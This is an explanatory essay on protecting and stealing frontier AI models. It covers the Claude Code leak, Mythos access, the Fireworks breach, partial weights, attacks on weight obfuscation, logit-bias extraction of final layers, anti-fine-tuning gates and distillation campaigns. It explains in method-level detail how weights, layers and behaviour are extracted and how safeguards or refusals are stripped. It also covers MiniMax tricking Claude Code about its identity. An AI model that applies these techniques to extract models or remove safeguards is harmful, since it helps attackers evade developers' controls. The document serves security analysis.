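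The project's developers later moved the main version to another programming language, Rust. ultraworkers' *claw-code* includes an installable program and a record of how closely it matches the original. The AI tool therefore produced a partial imitation in hours, but a more usable substitute took longer.

Jin described his work as a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the program writes new code from the description, but Jin had read the original. A Slashdot reader pointed to a separate Rust version whose makers had split the work between two AI agents, only one of which saw the leaked code. If courts accept that arrangement, one person can do overnight what used to take two teams of programmers.

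### What a rewrite does to copyright

Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not the ideas behind it or the tasks it performs. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, concluded that the Python version violated no copyright and that nobody could take it down.

He was probably too confident, because a close translation of a program can infringe copyright, just as an unauthorized translation of a novel can. In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Jenkins (2026) thought claw-code was likely a derivative work, meaning one based closely enough on the original to need permission, but she stressed that no court had tested the question.

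Anthropic's own copyright is also uncertain. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US law gives no copyright to work an AI creates without a human author. Anthropic could argue that its engineers used Claude as a tool and made the creative decisions themselves. If a court disagreed, part of the code might have no copyright protection, even against exact copying.

However the courts decide, rewriting makes takedowns much less effective. The owner can get an exact copy removed by showing that the files match, but for a rewrite has to argue about how similar two differently written programs are. The poster can also file a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. Other people may have published versions in more languages by then. Claw-code was still online when Jenkins wrote on April 30, and heise online's *Claude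 Code Leak* found it there in May.

### Plans that rely on slow rebuilding

An AI developer is probably making a mistake if it expects a secret harness to hold outsiders back for two years, as the judges expected of 3M's tape recorder. Jin's rewrite is not the best evidence for this, because he worked from the original, which is far easier than rebuilding a program nobody outside the company has seen. The rewrite is better evidence of how quickly people can turn leaked code into something harder to remove.

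Other evidence more strongly suggests that hiding a harness causes little delay. Outsiders had partly reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, because every customer had the compressed program. Several competing harnesses are open source. Barbaste and colleagues also describe Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines that scores in the same range on a software-repair test as systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough, because the developers reported their own scores and used different models. But it suggests that anyone with a good model can make the model useful without Anthropic's code.

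Kilo reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It cited a report that only about 1.6% of the leaked code deals directly with the model, and argued that the software around the model is the real product. Line counts are poor evidence for that, because much of a commercial harness handles permissions, error recovery and a convenient display. Customers pay for these features, but a person with a single harmful task may not need them.

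An AI tool can translate a program because the source code specifies what the program does, but it can't reproduce the model's weights from Claude Code's source, which doesn't specify what the model does. Anyone who wanted an equivalent model would still have to train one or copy the original's abilities through its answers.

### What outsiders gained

The table compares what was available to the public before and after the leak.

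| Part of the system | Before March 31 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | A compressed program, partly reverse-engineered | Readable source code |
| Unreleased features | Mostly secret | Dozens, many apparently finished |
| Measures against copying the model | Largely hidden | Open to study |
| Use of Claude models | Through an account | Through an account |
| Weights | Secret | Secret |
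| Customer data and credentials | Secret | Secret, according to Anthropic |

Competitors could study how Claude Code chose what to show the model, how it managed several agents at once and how it stored memories between sessions. They could also see features Anthropic planned to release, including one that let Claude keep working in the background while the user was away and another that had it reorganize its memories when idle. The code also contained internal test results, including one in which a newer model version did worse than an older one on a test of false claims. This information was commercially valuable, but most of it would not help anyone cause physical harm or break into a computer.

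The leak directly weakened one safeguard. Claude Code could add fake tool descriptions to its instructions, so that a rival who recorded the traffic to train a model would collect misleading data. These decoys work only as long as the rival can't tell which tools are fake. Anthropic can change them in a later version, but it then has to hide the new ones in a program that anyone can download. A second safeguard used cryptography to check that requests came from a genuine copy of Claude Code. Such a check can still work after its design is published if its key stays secret. But if the key is inside the program, the customer has it too, as was the case with DVD players.

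Readable code also makes security flaws easier to find. The security company Straiker published an analysis of possible weaknesses, with suggested fixes. But Check Point Research had already found flaws without the leaked source. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes these flaws, which Check Point disclosed in February, a month before the leak. A malicious project could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands, or send the user's login tokens to the attacker, before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic had fixed these flaws, so the leak only made it easier to find others.

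Some customers benefited as well. The developer Theo Browne complained that bugs in Claude Code had silently made some users consume 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and thought outsiders would have easily caught them if the code had been public. A Reddit user reported using Codex and the leaked source to find and patch the cause of such a problem. An owner who keeps a harness secret for safety reasons gives up this kind of help.

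### Competitors and attackers in the following months

A measurable gain for competitors is hard to find. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July versions of eight harnesses and found open imitation of Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points, and added a tool for importing Claude Code users' settings and past sessions. OpenHands, an open-source competitor, began reading Claude Code's plugin format. But customers write hooks and plugins themselves, so rivals could have copied these features without the leak. A competitor that had borrowed a less visible technique would have no reason to announce it. The comparison also can't separate the leak's influence from ordinary competition.

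The clearest harm was to people who wanted to try the leaked code. Attackers published malicious npm packages with names similar to those of the packages needed to compile it. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a later attack on ordinary Claude Code users to the leak, although attackers rarely explain how they found a flaw.

Experts disagreed about how serious the leak was. Paul Price, founder of the security firm Code Wall, told Business Insider it was "more embarrassing than detrimental," as quoted by Live in the Future. Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers understand how the company deploys its models and work around safeguards. Events so far fit Price's view better, but the attackers Paz described are the least likely to be noticed.

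### Representative Gottheimer's letter

Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) quotes an April 2 letter from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gottheimer called Claude critical to US national security operations and warned that if someone replicated it, "we sacrifice the competitive edge we have worked so diligently to maintain." He also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its safety rules, worried that attackers would use its coming Mythos model, and urged the company to stop Chinese firms from training their models on Claude's answers.

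As Anthropic's reply, Axios printed the statement the company had issued on the day of the leak, two days before the letter. It covered customer data and credentials but not replication. Gottheimer's fear of replication was mostly misplaced, since nobody can replicate Claude from its harness. His concern about Chinese companies copying Claude was better founded, because the leak had exposed measures meant to prevent that. In May, *RELEASE* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) praised Anthropic for a different change, which allowed companies that tested their software with Anthropic's help to share the security flaws they found.

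### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos

On April 21, three weeks after the code leak, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos, a restricted model that Anthropic considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. The code leak had not given outsiders the use of this model. The group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a small number of companies test it. Fortune (2026) attributed the access partly to a member of the group who worked for an outside contractor.

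The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the access was real. The purpose of the access is less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed an anonymous source's claim that the group had used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's systems.

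A few weeks of access to Mythos could be far more useful to an attacker than half a million lines of Claude Code's source. But the group did not have the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access. It can't stop people who copied Claude Code's source from using it.

In June, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, which essentially forced both offline, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. A developer can therefore cut off a hosted model's users even if they have done nothing wrong, as AACS LA did to a player's owners when it revoked the player's keys. The article reported that the sudden loss of access to Anthropic's models damaged international trust in American AI.

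Cutting off one group is less disruptive, but the developer has to notice the group first. The Mythos users kept their access for some time after the announcement, and Anthropic said it was "investigating a report", which suggests that it may have learned of them from journalists. If they had already used Mythos to find a serious flaw in a widely used program, they could have kept exploiting it after losing access, until someone else discovered and fixed it.

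## Incomplete weights: what a fragment of a model is worth

In October 2026, intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a California company that runs and trains AI models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. In November the company said the first breach had exposed some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models." Outsiders got complete weights when LLaMA leaked in 2023, but the Fireworks intruders apparently got models with something missing, and how much that limits them depends on what is missing.

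### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks discovered on October 6 that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On October 23 criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day they used it to run their own program on those machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that was after money.

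The phrase "incomplete models" comes from an update that Fireworks published on November 9. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links it to the early October breach and a limited set of accounts. News reports on the update don't identify the models or explain what made them incomplete. Yang (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, translated the phrase into Chinese as "unfinished model weights," which suggests that the intruders copied models partway through training. That is plausible, since customers train models on Fireworks, but the wording is Yang's, not the company's. The intruders may instead have copied only some of a finished model's files.

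A model taken halfway through training has all its layers and will run, though it may not yet do what its owner wanted. If the owner was adapting an open-weight model, a thief could already have downloaded the original, and gains only what the extra training had added so far. A model with missing files, by contrast, may not run at all until someone replaces them.

The stolen secrets did more visible damage than the models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes reports from three customers. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data held by Uber. A key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of coding-agent records, and credentials in those records led to a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. The third customer, Notion, said the attackers had reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces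 (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*).

Yang reports that the attackers wanted access tokens they could resell, so they may have picked up the model files by chance. Fireworks has been revoking the stolen credentials.

### Missing precision

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. At that precision, the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, takes up 130 gigabytes, compared with 32.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Someone who steals the 4-bit copy has a quarter of the data but still has an approximate value for every weight.

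A program makes such a copy by dividing the weights into small groups. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program picks 16 evenly spaced values for each group and replaces every weight with the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and no weight in the group's range moves by more than 0.05. The model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs at every step, so many of these errors cancel out. The program also has to save the spacing for each group, which is why the 4-bit file of the largest LLaMA was about 39 gigabytes instead of 32.5.

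A well-made 4-bit copy of a model is nearly as good as the 16-bit original. In 2022, Elias Frantar and colleagues reduced OPT-175B, a Meta model, from 16 bits to 4, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.34 to 8.37. Their method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity to 10.54. Going down to 3 bits did more damage, raising perplexity to 8.68 with their method and ruining the model with plain rounding.

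People use such copies for ordinary work. *MITRA* (2026) describes an assistant that helps physicists search their collaboration's internal documents. It runs a 4-bit copy of a 7.2-billion-parameter Mistral model on graphics cards with 15 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take up 14.4 gigabytes and leave almost no room for anything else.

A reduced-precision copy may be as good as the model the owner sells. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that companies typically store large commercial models at 4 or 8 bits per weight. A thief who copied the weights from the servers that answer customers would have exactly the model those customers use.

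In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, only in reduced-precision versions with roughly 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2 and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Other users soon converted the most precise version back to a 16-bit format, which couldn't restore the lost precision but let people train the model further with ordinary tools.

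Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy, which might help identify the leaker but did not stop anyone from using it. The company kept the full-precision weights private. This preserved a slight advantage in quality and a somewhat better starting point for further training, but it did little to keep the model's abilities from anyone.

A compressed copy is more useful to an amateur than the full model because it runs on much cheaper hardware, as compressed copies of LLaMA did. If only a compressed copy leaks, the owner should therefore assume that more people can run it than could run the full model.

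### Missing layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds a correction to the list before passing it on. The list stays the same length throughout, and its contents usually change only gradually. So the model can often still work if someone removes a few layers and connects the ones on either side.

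In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues tested how many layers a language model can lose. They removed a block of consecutive layers from several open-weight models, choosing the block that least changed the list of numbers passing through it, and briefly retrained each shortened model on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The Llama 2 models kept most of their score on the MMLU exam until about half of their layers were gone, then suddenly dropped to the level of guessing. Mistral 7B could lose about 35% of its layers before a similar drop, and the Qwen models about 20%.

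Those figures overstate how well a model works with missing layers. As the researchers removed more layers, the model got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text, even while its exam score held up. The researchers also chose which layers to remove, mostly later ones, whereas a thief can't choose which ones are missing.

The damage also depends on how the developer split the model into files. Many developers put a run of consecutive layers in each file, so a missing file leaves one gap in the stack. Meta put a slice of every layer in each file of the larger LLaMA models, so losing one file would have damaged all the layers, which is a different problem from the one Gromov's team studied.

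*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model's owner chooses which part to withhold. In its scenario, a company wants customers to run its model on their own machines without being able to copy it. The company puts a few layers inside secure hardware, which runs them without revealing their weights, and gives customers the rest.

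In these experiments, the attacker has every layer except the hidden ones and can query the complete model. The attacker fills in the missing weights with random numbers and retrains on about 51,000 examples. Huang and colleagues compared the rebuilt model with the original on sixteen tests. The table gives the rebuilt model's average score as a percentage of the original's, with the share of weights hidden in parentheses.

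| Model | Last layer hidden | First layer or layers hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9% (1.25%) | 21.9% (2.5%) | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% (3.16%) | 25.3% (3.16%) | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% (3.16%) | 22.5% (3.16%) | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% (3.16%) | 23.9% (6.25%) | 22.4% |

A score of around 22% means that the attack failed. Even a model that guesses gets some multiple-choice questions right, and on code, math and trivia these rebuilt models scored almost nothing. Someone with 97.5% of Llama 2 70B's weights did no better than someone who had none of them. (One passage in the paper gives the hidden share for that model as 1.25%, which would make the result even more striking.)

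Hiding the last layer gave much less protection. The attacker recovered 96.7% of Llama 2 70B's score on MMLU and 79.6% of its score on school math problems. Recovery was lower for programming and factual recall, at 58.6% and 40.1% on the hardest-hit tests, so the last layer contributes something that brief retraining doesn't replace.

### Why the first layers are harder to replace

Huang and colleagues also hid one layer at a time at different depths of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Recovery stayed near 20% when the hidden layer came before about the fourteenth, and rose when it came later. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, only hiding the very first layers gave strong protection, so an owner can't assume that hiding a layer at a depth that protects one model will protect another.

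This is likely because every later layer is trained to process the list of numbers in the form that the first layers produce. If the first layers contain random numbers, the later layers receive meaningless input, and the attacker has to rediscover that form with little guidance. If the last layer is missing, the earlier layers still do most of the processing, and the list needs only a final adjustment.

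However, an attacker who lacks a middle layer can do better than fill the gap with random numbers. Connecting the layers on either side of the gap, as Gromov's team did, often does little harm to the model. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much an owner gains by hiding a single middle layer. Leaving out the first layer is much less likely to work, because the second layer was never trained on raw input.

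The attacker's budget was also small. Stanford's Alpaca team used a similar number of examples and spent less than $600. The hidden first layers of Llama 2 70B contain roughly 1.75 billion weights, and a well-funded laboratory could train that many for far longer and on far more data. These results are good evidence that an amateur would fail to restore the first layers, but an owner can't infer from them whether a state would fail too.

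### How a public relative fills the gap

The attacker in those experiments also didn't use the most obvious source of replacement layers, a related public model. Companies often make a private model by training a public one a little further, which changes most of its weights only slightly. A thief whose copy lacks the first layers could take the public model's first layers and train the combination, which should be much easier than starting from random numbers.

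Attacks on disguised weights show how much a related public model can help an attacker. Secure hardware is too slow to run a whole model, so some designs let the device's ordinary graphics chip do the heavy multiplication. The chip gets only a disguised version of the weights, and the secure hardware corrects the results. The device's owner can read everything on the graphics chip, but the disguise is meant to keep them from working out the real weights.

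Each column in a table of weights can be thought of as an arrow with a length and a direction. Earlier disguises changed the arrows' lengths and shuffled their order. But further training barely changes an arrow's direction, so an attacker could match each disguised arrow to the arrow in the public model that points the same way, and undo the shuffling. In 2025, researchers proposed a disguise called ArrowCloak that also changes the directions. Before shuffling, it turns each column *w* into

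*p* × *w* + *q* × *v*

where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ from column to column and *v* is a secret arrow that is the same for all of them.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this disguise by exploiting the shared direction *v*. Because *v* appears in every column, it stands out when an attacker analyzes all the columns together. The attacker can then remove it and match what is left to the public model. Liu and colleagues recovered at least 99.92% of the original order. Their rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, even though the attack used none of the owner's data and did not query the originals.

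Using more secret arrows protects the model better. A rebuilt model still agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs with 64 arrows, but on only 48.05% with 512, which is no better than random guessing on a test with two possible answers. But each additional arrow also adds to the corrections the secure hardware has to make, and the design was meant to reduce that work.

In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several published ways of disguising weights all left traces of the original directions. Their attack combines several differently disguised copies of the same weights, then uses a small number of the model's answers to repair what is left. They also designed a stronger disguise, against which the attacker did no better on average than someone who could only query the model. But they tested it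 only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it, and they don't claim it is secure in general. Their test models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Sometimes the private part is a small add-on to a public model. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied methods that let one company train its add-on using another company's private data. Some of these methods show the data's owner the model's internal values during training. The data's owner could use the values for a single batch of 32 examples to build a copy that agreed with the original add-on on 99.2% of test inputs.

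That figure overstates the leak's effect, because the data's owner could already do well without the leaked values. On three of the four tasks, a model it trained alone gave the same answer as the add-on for up to 92.2% of inputs. The leak mattered more on the hardest task, where it raised agreement from at most 72.4% to between 82.9% and 93.0%, depending on the method.

An exposed base model can also weaken private models built on it. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that prompts defeating the base model's safeguards often work on the private models too.

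If a developer trains a model from scratch and never releases any version of it, thieves have no related public model to work from. But an earlier leak can give them one if the new model is only a further-trained copy of the leaked model.

### When only the last layer gets out

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could extract a small piece of a commercial model's weights just by using the service. They were the first to extract exact weights from such models, and they had OpenAI's permission.

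The attack depends on a language model's last step. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of, say, 2,048 numbers. The final layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce a score for each of the perhaps 100,000 entries in the vocabulary. Because the scores are computed from far fewer numbers, they can't all vary independently.

For example, suppose the list has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the vocabulary has four words, with the scores *a*, *b*, 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*. The third score always equals twice the first plus the second, whatever the question. An outsider who collects enough scores will notice such patterns and see that two numbers are enough to produce all four scores, so the list must have two numbers. The outsider can also work out the weights in the final layer from these patterns.

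The attack recovers the weights with one ambiguity. A model that stores *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* instead of *a* and *b*, with its final layer adjusted to match, could produce the same scores, so the outsider can't tell which version is the real one. If the list has *h* numbers and the table of weights is **W**, the attack recovers **W** × **G**, where **G** is an unknown table with *h* rows and *h* columns.

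Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, where they could check the answer. Pythia 1.4B uses a list of 2,048 numbers. Once they had collected 2,048 sets of scores, each new set was a combination of the earlier ones, apart from tiny rounding errors.

Commercial services did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely vocabulary entries, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 entries to steer the model's output. The researchers raised four entries at a time until they appeared in the top five, alongside a fifth used for comparison. They then recovered the four original scores from the probabilities by subtracting the boost. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get the complete set of scores for one prompt, then did the same for many prompts.

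| OpenAI model | Length of the list | Cost of finding the length | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the final layers of ada and babbage cost less than $20 in total. OpenAI confirmed that the team had found the correct lengths for the models' internal vectors. For the two larger models, the team found the length but did not extract the weights, and it deleted the data it had collected.

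OpenAI and Google both changed their services before the paper came out, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several defenses. A company can remove the feature that adjusts scores. It can also keep the feature but refuse to show probabilities when it is used, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding random noise to the scores is another option, though this may make the model less useful.

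The attack did not recover the rest of the weights because it relied on the final layer being unusually simple. That layer only multiplies and adds, so an outsider can work backwards from the scores with ordinary algebra. Earlier layers also contain steps whose output isn't proportional to their input, and customers never see their results directly. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for getting past the final layer, and they found no immediate practical use for the layer itself.

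The final layer is also a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Someone who had only these weights would still have to build the earlier layers, which turn a question into the list of numbers that the final layer uses. A single leaked DVD key exposed all the others because every step of the DVD calculation was easy to reverse, but in a language model only the last step is easy to reverse. An owner who loses the final layer therefore has almost as much reason as before to guard the rest.

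### Publishing most of a model and protecting the rest

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals with a small number of harmful examples. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer publish nearly all the weights but keep control of a small part that prevents this kind of training.

Their protected part is a gate that they place after the model's last layer. When a model learns from an example, the training software sends a correction backwards through the layers. The gate is meant to let through corrections from ordinary examples and block those from harmful ones. For a list of numbers *h*, it computes

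((*h***W**)*h*ᵀ)*h*

where **W** is a fixed table of numbers and ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Every term in the correction that passes back through the gate contains either *h***W** or *h***W**ᵀ. The researchers choose **W** so that both are close to zero for a collection of harmful examples. The layers before the gate then receive almost no correction from those examples, or from similar ones, and don't learn from them. A second component reverses the gate's effect on the model's answers, so that users get nearly the same output as before.

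The researchers tested six combinations of models and datasets. After harmful training, the models gave harmful answers about as often as before. On one dataset, BeaverTails, the gate was less precise, and the researchers had to give up some useful training for safety.

These results apply to an attacker with one 80-gigabyte graphics chip and about 100 harmful examples, who trains the published weights in the usual way. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, arguing that this would require far more resources than ordinary training. It also argues that someone with far greater resources could train their own harmful model.

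The proposal excludes attacks that delete components, which is hard to accept. The gate and the component after it are designed to cancel out, so an attacker who removed both should be left with the original model, which learns from harmful examples as easily as ever. Removing them would take a few lines of code unless something prevented it. The proposal relies on encrypting the protected part or tying it closely to the rest of the model, but the team built neither defense and doesn't present its work as a finished product.

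Hiding the first layers, as in the earlier experiments, is more likely to stop an attacker than hiding a gate that only makes the model refuse. The model doesn't work without its first layers, so they are an ingredient of the harm in the sense used in the worked example. An attacker doesn't need the gate and would rather be without it.

But everyone else needs the first layers too, for every word the model reads or writes. If these layers run on the owner's servers, the owner can cut off a user, but users need a connection to those servers to run the model. If the layers run in secure hardware on the user's own machine, their secrecy depends on that hardware. Zhou and colleagues give Intel's SGX as an example, but their analysis excludes attacks on the hardware itself, and researchers have extracted PowerDVD's keys from SGX.

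## Training methods and behaviour: copying what was never leaked

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the weights and code stayed private. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries a New York Times report, was the first public account. OpenAI's executives told employees in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The stolen details included nothing about customers, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

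Their reasoning was only partly sound. A private individual can't do much with notes on how to train a large model, because training one takes thousands of chips. But notes are easy to sell or post, and OpenAI could not know who would read them next. If one person could read the forum, a state's hackers presumably could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed safety projects at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries.

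Nobody appears to have publicly traced another company's model to the stolen details. That is weak evidence that the details were worthless, because outsiders can rarely tell when a model was built with a borrowed method.

Outsiders can also learn from a model without breaking in anywhere. They can ask it questions and train their own model on the answers.

### How distillation works

This is called distillation. The model that answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The student's developer usually works like this:

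1. It collects questions that exercise a skill it wants, such as fixing bugs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if the service shows it.
3. It discards bad answers. For code, it can do this automatically by running tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time. If the student gave the teacher's actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, and training adjusts the weights to make the total error smaller.
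5. It tests the student, finds what it still does badly, and collects more answers of that kind.

A student that gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1 has an error of 2.3, which falls to 0.1 once training raises that probability to 0.9. The student's weights never come to resemble the teacher's, and the two models may not have the same number of layers.

In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student model also sees the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other answer. Suppose the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A single answer shows only one of the words, so an outsider would have to ask the same question dozens of times to estimate the split. Commercial services show few of these probabilities, and many hide the model's full reasoning, so outsiders need more answers to learn the same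 amount.

They can partly get around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes accounts that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. The company traced these accounts to researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Anthropic also counted more than 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens and cost about $100,000 at $15 per million, a price Anthropic has charged for its mid-sized models. The student's developer still has to train a capable model first, which costs far more. Distillation mainly saves the developer the later stages of training and the experiments needed to get them right.

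### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI alleged that the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

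According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations," resellers that forward requests and hide their origin, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into responding as if it were a MiniMax product.

The agencies listed the models each company had copied and the skills it wanted, but outsiders can't check most of this from the lists, and some entries are puzzling. The agencies said that DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Yet its supposed sources include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek updated both of its models that year, which might explain why the list includes models newer than the original R1 and V3, but nobody could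 have copied Sonnet 4.5 in mid-2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published.

The agencies also concluded from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work, not a supplement. Size alone doesn't show this, because developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and a few billion is a tiny share. A small amount of the right data can matter a great deal late in training, but the agencies would have to show how the companies used it.

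The claim that several of these companies distilled American models is better supported, since Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations based on their own records. But both compete with the companies they accused, and the US government was in a wider dispute with China over AI.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, whose story appeared as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). There is some evidence for the second claim. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported that the American company Thinking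 Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to make training data. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. The last measure resembles the fake tools in Claude Code and has a similar weakness, because the agencies said the Chinese companies check answer quality to detect such tricks. It could also harm honest customers whom a developer wrongly suspects, and they would not know that their answers had got worse.

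Closing a distiller's account doesn't disable a student model that has already learned from the original model's answers. If the distiller then publishes the student's weights, people who could never have run a distillation campaign can download them.

### What a student learns well and badly

Distillation copies style much better than factual knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers rated about 70% of the imitators' as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but they had barely improved on tests of factual knowledge. A 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% of one set of factual questions correctly before training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 15% afterwards.

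When the researchers instead trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to that kind of question, its score rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. So copying one skill was much easier than copying a whole model.

Reasoning transferred well from one model to another in a test DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One practised on problems and learned from its own successes, and it solved 47.0% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. The other only studied about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by DeepSeek's much larger R1. It needed less computing power to train and solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1.

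DeepSeek owned the teacher model in this test, R1, so it could see R1's full reasoning and query it as often as it liked. An outsider who sees only R1's final answers should expect a weaker result.

A model trained on another model's answers also can't learn what those answers leave out. If the original model could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but refuses to, a distiller who collects its ordinary answers won't get that knowledge. Coding is different, because the copy can learn it from harmless examples and people can then use that skill to break into computers. The copy may also lack the original's refusals, since a developer who wants only the useful answers can leave refusals out of the training data. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April 2026 that such copying can strip away a model's guardrails.

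At an event on the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That is true of a student model that only imitates one teacher, but a company can combine what it learns from several teachers and then train the student further without them. His argument is stronger as a point about timing, because outsiders can't distill a model until its developer lets them use it.

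### What a training recipe adds to stolen weights

Stolen weights are a snapshot of one model, but later training methods may still improve it. If so, the owner has more reason to guard those methods after the theft than before.

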